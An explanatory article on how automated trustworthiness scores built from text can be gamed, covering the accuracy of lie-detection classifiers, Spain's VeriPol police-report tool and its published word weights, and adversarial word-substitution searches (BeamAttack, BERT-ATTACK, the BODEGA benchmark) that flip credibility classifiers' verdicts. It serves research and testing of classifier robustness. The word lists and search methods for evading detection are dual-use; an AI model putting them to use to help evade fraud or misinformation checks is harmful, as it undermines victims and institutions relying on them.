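# How automated trustworthiness scores based on text can be gamed, and what follows for the decisions that use them

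## What a trustworthiness score is and how its accuracy is measured

A trustworthiness score is a number that a computer model calculates from a text to rate how truthful, reliable or credible a statement, person or source is. Researchers and software vendors have built such scores for police forces, lenders, employers and online platforms, all of which receive more text than their staff can read carefully. Sometimes staff use the score only to choose which texts to read first. It can also inform a consequential decision, one that seriously affects someone's life, such as whether the police pursue a complaint or a bank grants a loan. Writers can influence the score through their choice of words. Gaming a score means changing the text to get a better number while the facts behind it stay the same.

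A "trustworthiness" score can rate several different things. It may rate whether a statement is true. Spain's national police, for example, used a program called VeriPol to estimate from the wording of a robbery report whether the report was false. A score may also rate whether a person is reliable, as when researchers predict from the text of an online loan request whether the borrower will repay. Or it may rate whether a source is credible, which online platforms want to judge with software that picks out articles written in the style of unreliable news sites. These ratings can easily differ, because an honest witness can be mistaken and a newspaper with a poor record can print a true story. Evidence that a model is accurate at one kind of rating is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate at another.

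### What the model learns from

Trustworthiness scores are indirect estimates, and most come from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "truthful" and "deceptive". *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They first turn each text into numbers, for instance by counting how often each word occurs. They then give those numbers to a learning algorithm, along with each text's label, the category someone has assigned to it. Finally, they test the classifier on labelled texts that they kept out of training.

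In this way, the algorithm can learn only which wording went with which label, and the label only records an event. For a police report, the event might be a confession that the report was false; for a loan request, a default; and for a news article, a fact-checker's verdict. A borrower who falls ill and cannot repay gets the same label as one who never meant to.

Labels from experiments aren't fully reliable either. Kleinberg and colleagues worked with a collection of stories by 5,047 people. Some were asked to recall an event from the past six months, write about it and add a short summary. Others were given only a summary and asked to invent a story to fit it. Each story's label records which instruction its writer got, but nobody can check whether each writer who was asked to recall an event did so faithfully.

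*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies in text. Only 12.46% of the reports used labels that a researcher could fully verify, for example because participants described an object or a video. Another 38% based the label on the instructions participants were given, as the story collection does. About 26% inferred it from other evidence, such as a court's decision or the impressions of human readers, who are poor at spotting lies.

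Labels can also coincide with differences in how the data were collected. A quarter of the reports used datasets with genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor and fake ones from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A classifier that separates the two groups may partly have learned to tell TripAdvisor users from paid workers. Its accuracy on that dataset would still be high, and Loconte and colleagues warn that this confound may inflate the reported results.

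Wording, then, is a weak proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, report that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated any simple verbal cue to deception that people can detect. A classifier can still do better than chance by combining many faint cues, but the writer controls all of them. A borrower can reword a paragraph in a minute but cannot easily alter five years of repayment records.

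### The gap between a survey and a text

A dataset from health research makes it possible to measure how far a text-based score differs from the survey score it is meant to estimate. In *Constructing a Testbed for Psychometric Natural Language Processing*, Abbasi, Dobolyi and Netemeyer (2020) surveyed more than 8,000 people about their trust in doctors. Respondents rated five statements, such as "All in all, you have complete trust in your doctor", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Directly below the survey, respondents explained in a few sentences why they trusted or distrusted their doctor. These explanations averaged 218 characters, or roughly forty words.

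A model has to predict the survey score from those forty words alone. *Constructing a Psychometric Testbed for Fair Natural Language Processing* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) tried several models on this task, using the full set of 8,502 people. One was BERT, a language model that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict words from their context, and which the researchers trained further on the survey answers. Its predictions correlated with the survey scores at 0.619, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. Squaring the correlation shows that the text accounted for about 38% of the variation in the scores.

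Abbasi and colleagues say the difference arises because the model makes errors and because what people write does not always match their own survey answers. Someone might agree with all five statements and then write only about the one appointment that went badly. A better model can make fewer errors, but it cannot recover an opinion that the writer left out. The conditions were also favourable, because the writers had just read the survey statements, the question was directly about trust, and nobody stood to gain from a high or low score.

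This score estimates how much the writer trusts somebody else, not how much anyone should trust the writer. A patient who distrusts every doctor may be completely honest. Researchers can reasonably check the score against a survey, because patients know whether they trust their doctor and have little reason to hide it. A survey wouldn't work for detecting lies, because liars have a strong reason to answer falsely, so researchers rely on confessions, instructions and verdicts instead.

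### How to count the errors

Suppose a police force scores eight reports, three of them false. The cases in the table are invented. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model rates the report as more likely to be false (other systems reverse the scale). The force flags every report that scores at or above a threshold, here 0.50.

| Report | In fact | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.50 |
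|---|---|---|---|
| A | False | 0.91 | Flagged, correctly |
| B | True | 0.74 | Flagged, wrongly: a false positive |
| C | False | 0.66 | Flagged, correctly |
| D | True | 0.42 | Passed, correctly |
| E | False | 0.35 | Passed, wrongly: a false negative |
| F | True | 0.28 | Passed, correctly |
| G | True | 0.20 | Passed, correctly |
| H | True | 0.12 | Passed, correctly |

A false positive is a case the model flags although nothing is wrong with it, here an honest victim who comes under suspicion. A false negative is a false report that the model fails to flag. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here six out of eight, or 75%. Recall is the share of false reports that the model catches, here two out of three, or 67%.

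AUC measures the ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the three false reports with each of the five true ones gives fifteen pairs. In twelve of them the false report has the higher score, so the AUC is 12/15, or 0.80. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

If the force lowers the threshold to 0.30, it catches report E, so recall rises to 100%. But it also flags report D, which puts two of the five honest people under suspicion instead of one. The AUC is still 0.80 and accuracy is still 75%, so an institution that knows only the accuracy of its software cannot tell these two policies apart.

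Gaming also affects the measures differently. If the threshold is back at 0.50 and report A's author rewords it until its score drops from 0.91 to 0.45, the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.73, a seemingly minor loss, but recall falls by half, from 67% to 33%. Recall is the measure to monitor when a decision depends on a threshold.

Real classifiers can also be more accurate on one kind of story than the other. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained a classifier on the collection of remembered and invented stories and tested it on 505 that were not used in training. Its accuracy was 78% and its AUC 0.86. It labelled 83% of the invented stories as deceptive, but also 27% of the truthful ones.

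Measured accuracy also depends on which cases are tested. In the health dataset, Abbasi and colleagues first reported an accuracy of about 81% for trust in doctors. They compared the quarter of respondents with the highest survey scores with the quarter with the lowest, and left out the middle half, where the distinction is hardest to draw. A lender or a police force has to score those middling cases too. The 2021 version kept all respondents, split them at the median, and reached an AUC of 0.845.

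### How accurate lie detection from text is

The best overall figure comes from a meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues, who pooled 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). The estimate assumes equal numbers of truths and lies, so guessing would score 50%. People without special methods do little better than guessing. Trained coders who check a statement against a list of criteria reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues describe a ceiling of 70–75% for detecting lies from words by any method.

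More advanced models have barely raised that ceiling. Compared with older statistical methods, BERT-type models did 3.5 percentage points better and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, did 1.2 points worse. Researchers had mostly prompted the large language models, asking for a verdict in plain words, without training them further on lies. The search for reports ended with 2025, so the comparison leaves out the strongest current models. Still, if the cues in the text are faint and the labels are unreliable, a more capable model has limited room to improve.

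The average is a poor guide to any single system. Nearly all of the variation in the results (99.6%) came from real differences between studies and datasets rather than chance. Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, and only 24% of the models had been tested this way. An institution that buys a classifier always uses it on texts from outside the training dataset.

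The chance that a flagged statement is a lie also depends on how common lies are, so it can be far below 74.4%. If 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a model correctly classifies 74.4% of the true reports and 74.4% of the false ones, it flags about 37 false reports and 243 true ones. About 87% of the flagged reports are therefore true. The review found a related weakness in the published models. When 90% of the texts belonged to one category, the models' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% achieved by always choosing the more common category.

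The range of lies in the data is also narrow. Of the 289 reports, 41.5% were about fake reviews, 82% used English texts, and 64% dealt with outright fabrication. Only five were specifically about lies embedded in a mostly true account, although that is a common way to lie. Loconte and colleagues excluded research on fake news, so their figure does not apply to the credibility of sources. It also does not measure how well a lender can predict who will repay.

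Writers who have the software in mind are the largest omission for the question of gaming. Most of the liars in these datasets were following an experimenter's instructions or trying to convince a human reader. Spam was the subject of 8% of the reports, and its writers may have been thinking of filters, but the review did not record whether any writer was trying to mislead a classifier. One included report, the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, had a language model rewrite lies so that they would pass as true, but the pooled analysis has no separate estimate for such texts. So the 74.4% describes how models perform on writers who mostly were not trying to mislead them, whereas an applicant or complainant who knows that software will score the text has good reason to try to mislead it.

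## How VeriPol turned the words of a police report into a score

From October 2018 to October 2024, Spain's National Police used VeriPol on reports of violent robbery, purse snatching and pickpocketing. Its main target was insurance fraud, such as inventing the theft of a phone. Its four developers, one of them a police officer, published their method and the weight the program gave each word. An outsider can therefore work out a report's score and see which changes of wording would have changed it.

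### One officer's labels

*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) is based on 1,122 robbery reports filed in Spain in 2015. An officer with long experience of interrogation spent two years sorting them into 534 true and 588 false reports. He discarded many others because he could not determine whether they were true. The reports he kept came from closed cases, in which typically either the complainant had admitted lying or the police had evidence that the robbery had happened.

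These data had an advantage over most research on lying because the liars had told their stories to the police, at the risk of prosecution, rather than to an experimenter. But a liar who convinced the police was never labelled a liar, so the program learned to recognise the kind of false report that officers were already catching. Leaving out the uncertain cases also made the task easier than the one police face, and those are the cases officers most need help with. Since a single officer did all the labelling, nobody knows how often a colleague would have disagreed with him.

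### From words to features

The program first put each text in lower case, dropped common words such as articles and conjunctions, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, or lemmas. "He grabbed the chains" would become "grab chain".

The developers also deleted the names of provinces and regions. In 2015 the police had identified as many as 20% of robbery reports as false in some urban areas and none in others. Experts attributed the difference to the skill and priorities of the local police, not to the honesty of the residents. With the place names left in, the program could have learned to rate reports as more likely to be false because they named a place where the police looked harder for lies.

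Next, the program turned the text into features, the numbers that a model calculates with. It counted each lemma, the words in each grammatical category (negations, pronouns, articles and so on), and the words and sentences in the whole report. It recorded every count in four ways. If "cash" occurs twice in a report of 200 counted words, its frequency is 2, its binary value is 1 because the word is present, its logarithm is about 0.69, and its ratio is 2/200, or 0.01.

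With so many features and only 1,122 reports, some words will match the labels by pure chance. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues therefore removed every lemma that occurred in 1% of the reports or fewer, as well as those that occurred in nearly all of them with little variation. They then applied LASSO, a way of fitting a model that penalises large coefficients (the weights on the features). It looks for the coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on that minimise

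prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a coefficient saves the same amount at every step down to zero, so weak features end up at exactly zero and drop out. The developers tried 100 values of λ and kept the features from the most accurate version.

On those features they fitted the final model, a ridge logistic regression, which penalises squares instead:

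prediction error + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

Ridge regression penalizes the square of each coefficient. The square of a small number is tiny, so the method shrinks the coefficients but keeps all the features. This makes it harder for any single word to dominate the result. The published model has roughly 130 features.

### From features to a probability

To score a new report, the model multiplies each feature by its coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

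z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of the features, b₀ is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the report is false. A sum of zero gives a p of 50%. Features with positive coefficients raise p, and those with negative coefficients lower it.

If a report's other wording puts it at exactly 50%, adding the words "day", "lawyer" and "bus" changes the score according to their published coefficients, which are +0.4825, +0.4307 and −0.5166 respectively. The model checks only whether each of these words is present.

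| Words added | Sum (z) | Estimated probability of falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| "day" | 0.4825 | 62% |
| "day", "lawyer" | 0.9132 | 71% |
| "day", "lawyer", "bus" | 0.3966 | 60% |

Adding the verb "to drag", which has a coefficient of −0.4837, would bring this report's estimate below 50%, from 60% to 48%. Words have less effect when the estimate is already close to 0% or 100%. For example, adding "bus" to a report with an estimate of 90% lowers it only to 84%.

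The example holds all other features fixed, but a real edit would change some of them. A sentence about a bus also adds length, nouns and perhaps a pronoun, and the model has coefficients for those too.

Coefficients also can't be compared across the four versions of a count. The coefficient for "helmet" is 26.93, about 56 times that for "day", but it is multiplied by a ratio, the word's share of the counted words in the report. A single "helmet" among 300 counted words has a ratio of 1/300, so it adds only 0.09 to the sum, compared with 0.48 for "day".

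One ratio in effect measures the length of the report. Every report contains a standard warning about making a statement in "disregard" of the truth, and that word has a coefficient of 29.91. The word occurs once, so it makes up a larger share of a short report, adding about 0.30 to the sum in a report of 100 counted words but 0.07 in one of 400. A longer story gets a lower score from this feature, whatever the extra sentences are about.

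The developers found a plausible pattern in the coefficients. True reports more often described the attacker's face or build, a struggle, a witness or a visit to a doctor. False reports focused on the stolen object, especially an expensive phone, and more often used negations and described attackers who came from behind or wore a motorcycle helmet. The developers concluded that liars give less detail, and noted that research on fake reviews had found the same. But some honest victims have little detail to give. Someone robbed from behind by a rider in a helmet cannot describe the rider's face, and that makes the model more likely to classify the report as false.

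Some coefficients are harder to interpret. The word "Grand", from the phone name Samsung Galaxy Grand, has a negative coefficient, which points to a true report, but the developers' discussion lists it among the signs of a false one. "To start" appears on both sides of the published list, presumably because two Spanish verbs share one English translation.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, accompanied its investigation *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* with a game in which readers could try out such wording. The game used 15 words that raise the estimate and 17 that lower it. Civio had to work from the English translation because the developers did not supply the Spanish originals, and it included only words whose meaning was clear from the paper.

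Civio's word list reliably shows whether each word raises or lowers the score, but not by how much. It gives "day" a weight of 0.48 and "even" a weight of 72.31, and Civio describes higher values as more influential. But the weight for "even" is multiplied by the word's share of the counted words, so using it once in a report of 300 counted words moves the sum by 0.24, half as much as "day". The developers foresaw that people might study the model to game it, and wrote in their abstract that it can reveal "how to get away with false reporting".

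### Whose words the program read

A police officer wrote the report, so a complainant could not simply type the right words into it. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, quoted an officer in its 2020 article *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*: "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says". Officers put the story in their own words and begin most sentences with "that". Their VeriPol training included how to write in a way that the software could process.

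A central objection in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) is that VeriPol "analyses the story that the police officer writes himself", as quoted by Civio. The model was never given the liars' own words, although the developers promise insight into "how we lie to the police" in their paper's title. A human-rights organisation commissioned the assessment, which covers three Spanish prediction tools and was written by lawyers, statisticians and mathematicians, most of them at the University of Valencia.

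An officer's first impression could therefore influence the score. An officer who doubts a complainant might ask fewer questions and write a short report full of phrases like "could not see" or "could not recognise". Both features raise the score, which the officer may then take as independent confirmation of the doubt. A more sympathetic officer who asks about witnesses and injuries will produce a longer report with a lower score. VeriPol was at least scoring the same kind of text it had learned from, since officers had also written those reports.

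Complainants could still influence the score through what they claimed had happened. Swapping one word for a synonym would often have achieved nothing, because the officer might have replaced it anyway. An added detail, such as a bus, a neighbour or a struggle, would have been more likely to survive the officer's rewriting. Such additions change the meaning of the story, but a liar could easily make them. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues did not test how easily people could manipulate the score in this way.

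Martínez Garay also warns that the program might wrongly flag reports from people with weaker Spanish, less education or a regional way of speaking more often than reports from others. The developers published no error rates for separate groups, so outsiders cannot check this. The assessment describes many of its conclusions about VeriPol as conjecture, for lack of data. Police officials said in 2022 that they knew of the problem, and that the score never bound the officer handling the case.

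### How well it sorted the test reports

To test the model, the developers held out one report, trained on the other 1,121 and scored the held-out report. They repeated this for every report. The results at a threshold of 0.5 were as follows:

| | Model's verdict: false | Model's verdict: true |
|---|---|---|
| 588 false reports | 545 | 43 |
| 534 true reports | 52 | 482 |

The model's accuracy was 91.5% (95% confidence interval 89.8% to 93.1%). Its sensitivity (recall), the share of false reports that it flagged, was 0.927. Its specificity, the share of true reports that it passed, was 0.903, so it wrongly flagged almost one true report in ten. The AUC was 0.97. A support vector machine, which is less transparent, did about as well, but the developers preferred ridge regression because people can read its coefficients.

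They also gave 659 of the reports, without labels, to two police officers.

| | Accuracy | False reports caught | True reports wrongly called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPol | 92.7% | 95.6% | 11.2% |
| Officer 1 | 76.0% | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Officer 2 | 72.6% | 96.8% | 61.2% |

This is the strongest evidence in the developers' favour. Officer 2 caught slightly more of the false reports than the program did, but only by disbelieving most of the honest victims. If officers judge real reports this way, a program that wrongly suspects one honest person in nine could protect victims. However, the comparison put the officers at a disadvantage because they had only anonymised text. In a police station, they can question the complainant, check the location and look for cameras.

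Press accounts give other figures. The Engineer, a British trade magazine, reported an accuracy of "over 80 per cent". AlgorithmWatch reported that the program mislabelled 5 in 100 true reports and 11 in 100 false ones, but it swapped the two error rates, and the higher one applied to people who were telling the truth.

VeriPol's accuracy of 91.5% is also far above the average of 74.4% that Loconte and colleagues estimated for lie detection from text. Real police reports may well contain stronger cues than stories written for experiments, but part of the gap probably comes from the selection of clear-cut cases, and part may come from the test itself. The developers do not make clear whether they repeated the LASSO step each time they held out a report. If they chose the features once, using all 1,122 reports, then the test reports influenced which features were chosen, and the accuracy would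 look better than it was. A test on new reports, from a later year and labelled by other officers, would have shown whether the accuracy was inflated.

### What a flag meant in a police station

About half the reports in the test sample were false, which need not match the share among the reports police receive. The developers give two very different figures for that share. According to official statistics, police proved 3.98% of robbery reports false in 2015, which is a minimum because some lies go undetected. The other figure, 57.68%, comes from the police department that was most successful at exposing false reports, with 154 proven cases that year. The developers suggest that the national share could be similar to this second figure, since 81.25% of registered robbery cases remained open.

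The argument for the higher figure is weak. Robbers are often strangers who are gone in seconds, so a case can easily stay open even when the robbery was real. The department with the highest rate in the country is also an extreme case. Its officers may have been unusually skilled, but they may also have received unusually many false reports or been unusually ready to disbelieve people.

The value of a flag depends greatly on which figure is right. The table applies the test's error rates to 10,000 reports.

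| | If 3.98% are false | If 57.68% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 398 | 5,768 |
| False reports flagged | 369 | 5,346 |
| True reports flagged | 935 | 412 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 93% |

At the lower rate of false reports, most of the people the program flags are real robbery victims, while at the higher rate nearly all of them are lying. A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when about 9.5% of reports are false, and the police did not know whether the actual rate was above or below that.

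The percentage that the program showed has the same weakness. A model trained on a sample that is about half false gives probabilities suited to such a sample. Suppose it gives a report a 71% chance of being false, which is odds of about 2.5 to 1. Adjusting this for a station where 3.98% of reports are false means dividing by the odds in the training sample (588/534, or 1.10) and multiplying by the odds at the station (0.0415). This gives odds of about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of roughly 9%. At a station where 57.68% of reports are false, the same 71% becomes 76%. Training on a balanced sample is a sensible way to learn about a rare category, but the output then needs this correction, and Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues do not describe one.

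The developers advised officers to adjust the threshold based on experience, or to use the score only to decide which cases to look at first. Most of the honest reports that the model flagged had scores close to 0.5, so a higher threshold would have left many of them unflagged. Ranking cases was probably the most defensible use of the tool, since a ranking doesn't depend on the share of false reports the way a verdict does.

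### The pilot and its confessions

In June 2017 the police tried out VeriPol for a week in Murcia and a week in Málaga. Two officers expert in false reports and in the program visited each city, installed the software, gave a short course and supervised the work. VeriPol scored all new robbery reports and all cases still open from 2017. Officers then called in complainants whose reports had a high score and questioned them. According to the developers, 83.54% of those questioned confessed to lying.

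The paper also reports a large rise in the number of false reports exposed. From 2008 to 2016, the June average was 3.33 in Murcia and 12.14 in Málaga. For the pilot, the paper's text gives 25 and 39, but its table gives 31 and 49. Neither pair fits both of the confession rates published for the two cities, so the 83.54% is best treated as approximate.

The rise is too large for a counting error to explain, but the pilot week differed from a normal June in more than the software. Officers worked through a backlog of several months alongside visiting experts, with a clear instruction to look for lies. No comparison group of stations had the same experts and backlog without the program, so the pilot cannot show how many of the extra confessions were due to the score.

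The developers treat the confession rate as a lower limit on the share of flags that were right, because the police closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed, and some who had lied may not have confessed. This works only if no innocent person confesses. False confessions happen, and the developers' literature review mentions research on them. Somebody who has lost a phone, and is told by an officer that a computer has classed the report as "probably false", may decide that withdrawing it is the quickest way to get home. If one confession in ten were false, the share of questioned complainants who had lied and confessed would be about 75%, not 83.54%.

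Confessions are also a poor test because the score helped to produce them. Officers questioned people the program had flagged, and officers who believed in the program may have questioned them harder. Nobody interviewed a comparable group of complainants with low scores, some of whom might also have confessed, so the pilot results cannot be used to estimate how many lies the program missed.

The developers don't report how many cases VeriPol scored or flagged during the pilot. Those numbers could have helped show whether the true share of false reports was nearer to 4% or to 58%. Without them, the confession rate of 83.54% is compatible with a wide range of shares. If officers questioned everyone whose report scored above the 0.5 threshold, and confessions were a perfect measure of which reports were false, the error rates from the test would imply that about 35% of the reports were false.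 If officers questioned only the people whose reports scored highest, the share could have been much lower.

All 21 officers and officials who answered a questionnaire after the pilot found the program useful and easy to use. The Spanish Police Foundation gave the research an award, and the Ministry of the Interior introduced VeriPol nationally the following year.

### Use, decline and withdrawal

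In daily police work, using VeriPol was optional. The officer who took the report did not run the program, but an investigator could run it later by pressing a button and then decide whether to question the complainant again. Officials said they had trained 670 officers, mainly to conduct that second conversation politely and to keep in mind that the complainant might be innocent. They also said they preferred to let some false reports through, because treating a true report as false would leave a victim without protection.

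VeriPol analysed about 84,000 complaints in its first two years, according to ministry figures that AlgorithmWatch obtained. In 2019, the only full year in that period, it analysed 49,702, and 2,338 of them led to a case against the complainant for inventing a crime. That is 4.7%, close to the official rate from before the program existed. Those cases were not based on the score alone, so they can't be counted as the program's successes.

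A source at the ministry also said that VeriPol flagged about 5% of complaints, which is hard to reconcile with the published test. In that test, the program flagged 9.7% of true reports and 92.7% of false ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 9.7% of all reports, however many were false. Perhaps the source confused flags with the 4.7% of complaints that led to a case. If not, either officers were using a threshold much higher than 0.5, or the program was behaving differently than it had in the test.

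By 2022 the use of VeriPol had fallen sharply, and the police ran only 3,762 complaints through it that year, up to October. They explained that the 511 false robbery reports they found in 2022 included those found by any method, and that they could not tell in how many of those cases an officer had used the program. Civio nevertheless presents the 511 as part of the 3,762. The figures can't be used to measure VeriPol's accuracy.

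Officials blamed the decline on the age of the model. The developers had let the police use it for free but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it, and the two sides had not yet signed an agreement. Apart from about a thousand reports added in the first year, VeriPol still relied on the language and stolen goods in reports from 2015. The police no longer wanted to encourage its use because they could not be sure it was as reliable as before, and they had not run a new study to check. Several officers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch said the program was inaccurate or did not fit their daily work.

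The developers also hoped that fewer people would lie if they knew a computer would check their reports, an effect that does not depend on the tool's accuracy. The ministry told AlgorithmWatch that detected cases of invented crime had fallen since the launch. Police records show that false violent-robbery reports fell from 1,685 in 2015 to 1,306 in 2018 and 1,212 in 2019, then to 640 in 2020. However, most of the fall before the pandemic had happened by the end of 2018, when VeriPol had been in use for less than three months, and the lockdowns of 2020 kept people off the streets.

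A change in the law may also have reduced the number of reports recorded as false. Since a reform in 2015, the police generally no longer send reports without a known suspect to a judge. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a false report is not the crime of inventing an offence if it starts no court proceedings. Officers then had less reason to record such reports as false. The police said that deterrence might explain part of the decline but that they could not prove it.

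The same lack of records hampered people outside the force. Martínez Garay accepts that VeriPol, like the other two tools, appears to have been designed seriously and rigorously, but says it has the least information available of the three. In February 2023 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specifications, and the ministry refused. Civio complained to Spain's Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which ordered the ministry that October to hand over the information, but Civio received links to press releases about the launch and the award.

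In December 2024 Civio tried again, asking which stations had installed VeriPol, how many cases it had processed each year and what share it had classified as false. The ministry replied that the police had stopped using the program on 21 October 2024 because it lacked validity in judicial proceedings.

That explanation doesn't settle whether VeriPol was accurate. Its developers had designed the score to help officers decide whom to question, not to serve as evidence in court, and a tool can be useful for the first purpose without being fit for the second. The timing suggests two other possible motives for the halt. Three months earlier, Spain's official gazette had published the EU's AI Act, which classes polygraph-like tools as high-risk. The other possible motive is the Valencia assessment, which Civio dates to late September 2024, although the publisher says the English edition, *Three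 predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), came out on 23 October, two days after the halt. The ministry cited neither the Act nor the assessment as a reason.

It also refused to release the usage figures. Civio complained a second time to the transparency council, which had not ruled when the article appeared. Without those figures, nobody outside the police can work out how many people VeriPol flagged in its six years, or how many of them had really been robbed.

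## How testers find small edits that change a score

Most classifiers are harder to study from outside than VeriPol, whose weights are public. Their owners keep them private, and in a model such as BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so there is no fixed list of word weights. Researchers instead make a small edit to a text, run it through the classifier and check whether the score changes.

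The target model is the classifier that testers are trying to mislead, and a query is one run of a text through it. If an edit makes the verdict wrong but the text still means the same to a human reader, the edited text is an adversarial example. The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts whose verdict the testers reversed.

### The search, step by step

A typical search program starts by ranking the words in a text by their effect on the score. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, do this by hiding one word at a time:

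importance of word w = o(S) − o(S with w hidden)

Here S is the text and o is the target model's raw output for the correct label, before the model converts it into a probability. VeriPol's sum z was also a raw output. If o is 3.0 for the full text and 1.2 with a word hidden, that word's importance is 1.8.

The program then looks for replacements, starting with the most important word. Many programs use a language model such as BERT, which can list the words most likely to fill a gap in a sentence. Others take synonyms from a dictionary database. The program discards candidates that fail its checks on meaning or grammar, such as a noun in place of a verb, and tries the rest on the target model. The search ends if the verdict changes. Otherwise, the program keeps the replacement that moved the score furthest and moves to the next word.

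A poor early choice can make this "greedy" search change more words than necessary. Fazla and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several partly edited versions at each step. With two versions and six possible changes to each, the program tests twelve texts per step and keeps the best two. It collects several versions that reverse the verdict and returns the one closest to the original.

All this is a black-box attack, since the program needs the model's scores but not its inner workings. (Some researchers say "grey-box" when the attacker sees a numerical score and not just a verdict.)

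*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives a real example. A small neural network classified a sentence defending the Trump administration's record on Russia as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. The sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left". BERT-ATTACK, a search program that takes replacement words from the language model BERT, tried 26 versions. Changing "Despite" to "Given" switched the verdict to "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty. The estimated probability of propaganda fell from about 95% to 45%, so a confident verdict can still be easy to reverse.

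The edit slightly changes the meaning. "Despite" presents the left's reaction as an objection to the claim, whereas "given" presents it as a reason for the claim. But the loaded phrase "hysteria of the left" is still there, and most readers would presumably still call the sentence propaganda. Testers often settle for a weaker standard than identical meaning, requiring only that the correct label stay the same.

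### Characters, words and phrases

Search programs differ in how much text they change at a time. Character edits add, remove or swap letters, or replace a letter with a look-alike, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case l. They work because a misspelling that a person barely notices can turn a word into one the model doesn't recognise. Word edits replace one word with another, and phrase edits reword a phrase or a whole sentence.

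The table compares one program of each kind on news articles, with results averaged over four target models. The similarity scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no difference from the original.

| Program | What it changes | Verdicts reversed | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of characters | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 391 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 |
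| SCPN | Whole sentences | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 12 |

Character edits barely alter the text but often fail to change the verdict. SCPN, which paraphrases the text, reverses most verdicts with very few queries, but its output has almost nothing in common with the original article. It generates paraphrases without using the target model's scores, so it can't limit its changes to the ones needed. Word edits are the usual compromise, and most research focuses on them.

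### Why "small" is hard to define for text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where "small" has a natural meaning. A tester can add noise to a photograph that is too faint for people to see, even beside the original. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that text has no equivalent. Anyone who compares the two versions of a text can see any change of wording.

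The number of changed letters also doesn't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. One program took the statement that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film and changed the year to 1987. This one-character edit makes a true claim false, so a fact-checking model is right to reject it. Percentages can make edits seem smaller than they are. Fazla and colleagues replaced an average of 4.8% of the words in news articles, which is about 34 words in a 700-word article.

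Testers therefore apply several constraints. Tonni and colleagues list four: the edited text should keep the meaning, be grammatical, share most of its wording with the original, and not make a reader suspicious. Software can estimate the first three. For example, it can compare meanings by converting both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are.

It is harder to automate checking whether a reader would suspect an edit, so researchers ask people. In an earlier test that Tonni and colleagues discuss, ten judges read film reviews and decided whether a computer had altered each one. They were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When a program changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities", along with two other words, seven of the ten suspected a computer. When it changed only "special" to "singular" in another review, one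 judge suspected a computer, the same number as for the original version. Half the judges also suspected an unaltered review written by a human, so odd wording alone does not prove manipulation.

### How BODEGA scores an edit

Before 2023, nearly every study of attacks on credibility classifiers used its own data, target model and definition of success, so their results were hard to compare. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built a common test called BODEGA, which has four tasks:

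- **Hyperpartisan news:** the classifier judges from a whole article whether it comes from a strongly partisan source. The label belongs to the source, not the article.
- **Propaganda:** it judges whether a single sentence uses any of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving.
- **Fact-checking:** it judges whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim.
- **Rumours:** it judges whether a Twitter thread began with information from an unreliable source.

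BODEGA gives each edited text a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The character score is

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

The developers illustrate the problem with a false alarm about fallout: "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" A filter that has learned from similar scares might block it, so the writer changes "approaching" to "coming". This takes seven single-character edits (five deletions and two replacements). The original has 67 characters including spaces, so the character score is 1 − 7/67, or 0.90.

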